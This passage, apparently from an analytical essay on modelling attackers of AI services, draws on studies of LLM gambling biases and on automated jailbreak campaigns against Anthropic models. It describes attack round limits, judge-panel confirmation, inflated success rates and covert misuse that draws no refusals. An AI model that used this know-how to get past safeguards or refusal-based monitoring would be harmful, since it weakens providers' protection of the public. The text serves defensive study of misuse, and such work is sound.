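In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) did let models quit whenever they liked. Six models started with $100 on a slot machine that kept an average of 10% of every bet. When each bet was fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models chose their own bets, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

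A follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, showed that the freedom to change the bet mattered. With a fixed bet of $70, the model usually stopped at its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could change the bet every round, it played for about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. In a related investment game, models that set their own profit targets raised them during play in nearly half of the games, like the naive gambler in prospect theory, who plans when to stop and then abandons the plan.

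These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and their behaviour changed with instructions. Models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets, but telling them to maximise expected value reduced this increase. Bose also found that one sentence describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and independent-minded could reverse a framing effect.

An agent's biases may change whenever its model or prompt changes, so a defender who had measured them would have to measure them again each time, usually without knowing that a change had happened. An operator who noticed that an agent gave up too early could also rewrite its instructions, while a person's habits are much harder to change.

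### The operator's budget

A person still pays for the software and decides what it is for, so behavioural models may apply one level up. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. No human expert took part in the attacks themselves. A panel of five other models reviewed the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree before one counted. The attacks produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. (The totals are not comparable, because Fable 5.1 faced fewer kinds of attack.)

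People set the limits in advance. One kind of attack could run for at most 12 rounds per request, and the researchers dropped it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost of a whole campaign. No model of frustration after a single refusal would have predicted that decision. More rounds might not have achieved much anyway, since successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two.

A program can also stop because it wrongly flags an answer as a success. In the 12-round attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the program had flagged. A flagged success could end the search, so many searches may have ended with answers that were useless to an attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar problem with repeated requests. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when another model judged the answers.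 A person working by hand would usually notice that an answer was useless and carry on.

The fixed budget in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is more realistic for an unattended program than for a person, because a program with a $500 limit stops at $500. But the operator can still raise the limit, and bias could affect that decision. Someone who has spent $500 without success might pay for another run to avoid writing off the first. They might also see a single $500 bill as a clear loss, even though the same failures billed at five cents each would hardly have bothered them. No published study appears to have measured how often operators extend a failed campaign.

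A provider would find these decisions hard to study, because its records contain thousands of attempts for each one. Suppose an operator runs a program in batches of 3,000 attempts and has a 30% chance of giving up after each failed batch. The average quitting rate is 0.01% per attempt, but the actual chance of quitting is zero after each of the first 2,999 attempts in a batch and 30% after the last. The provider would do better to count batches, if it could link the accounts involved and recognise where each batch ended.

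*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that some misuse triggers no refusals. A fall in refusals therefore need not mean a fall in misuse, and a behavioural model would also have to use evidence other than refusals.
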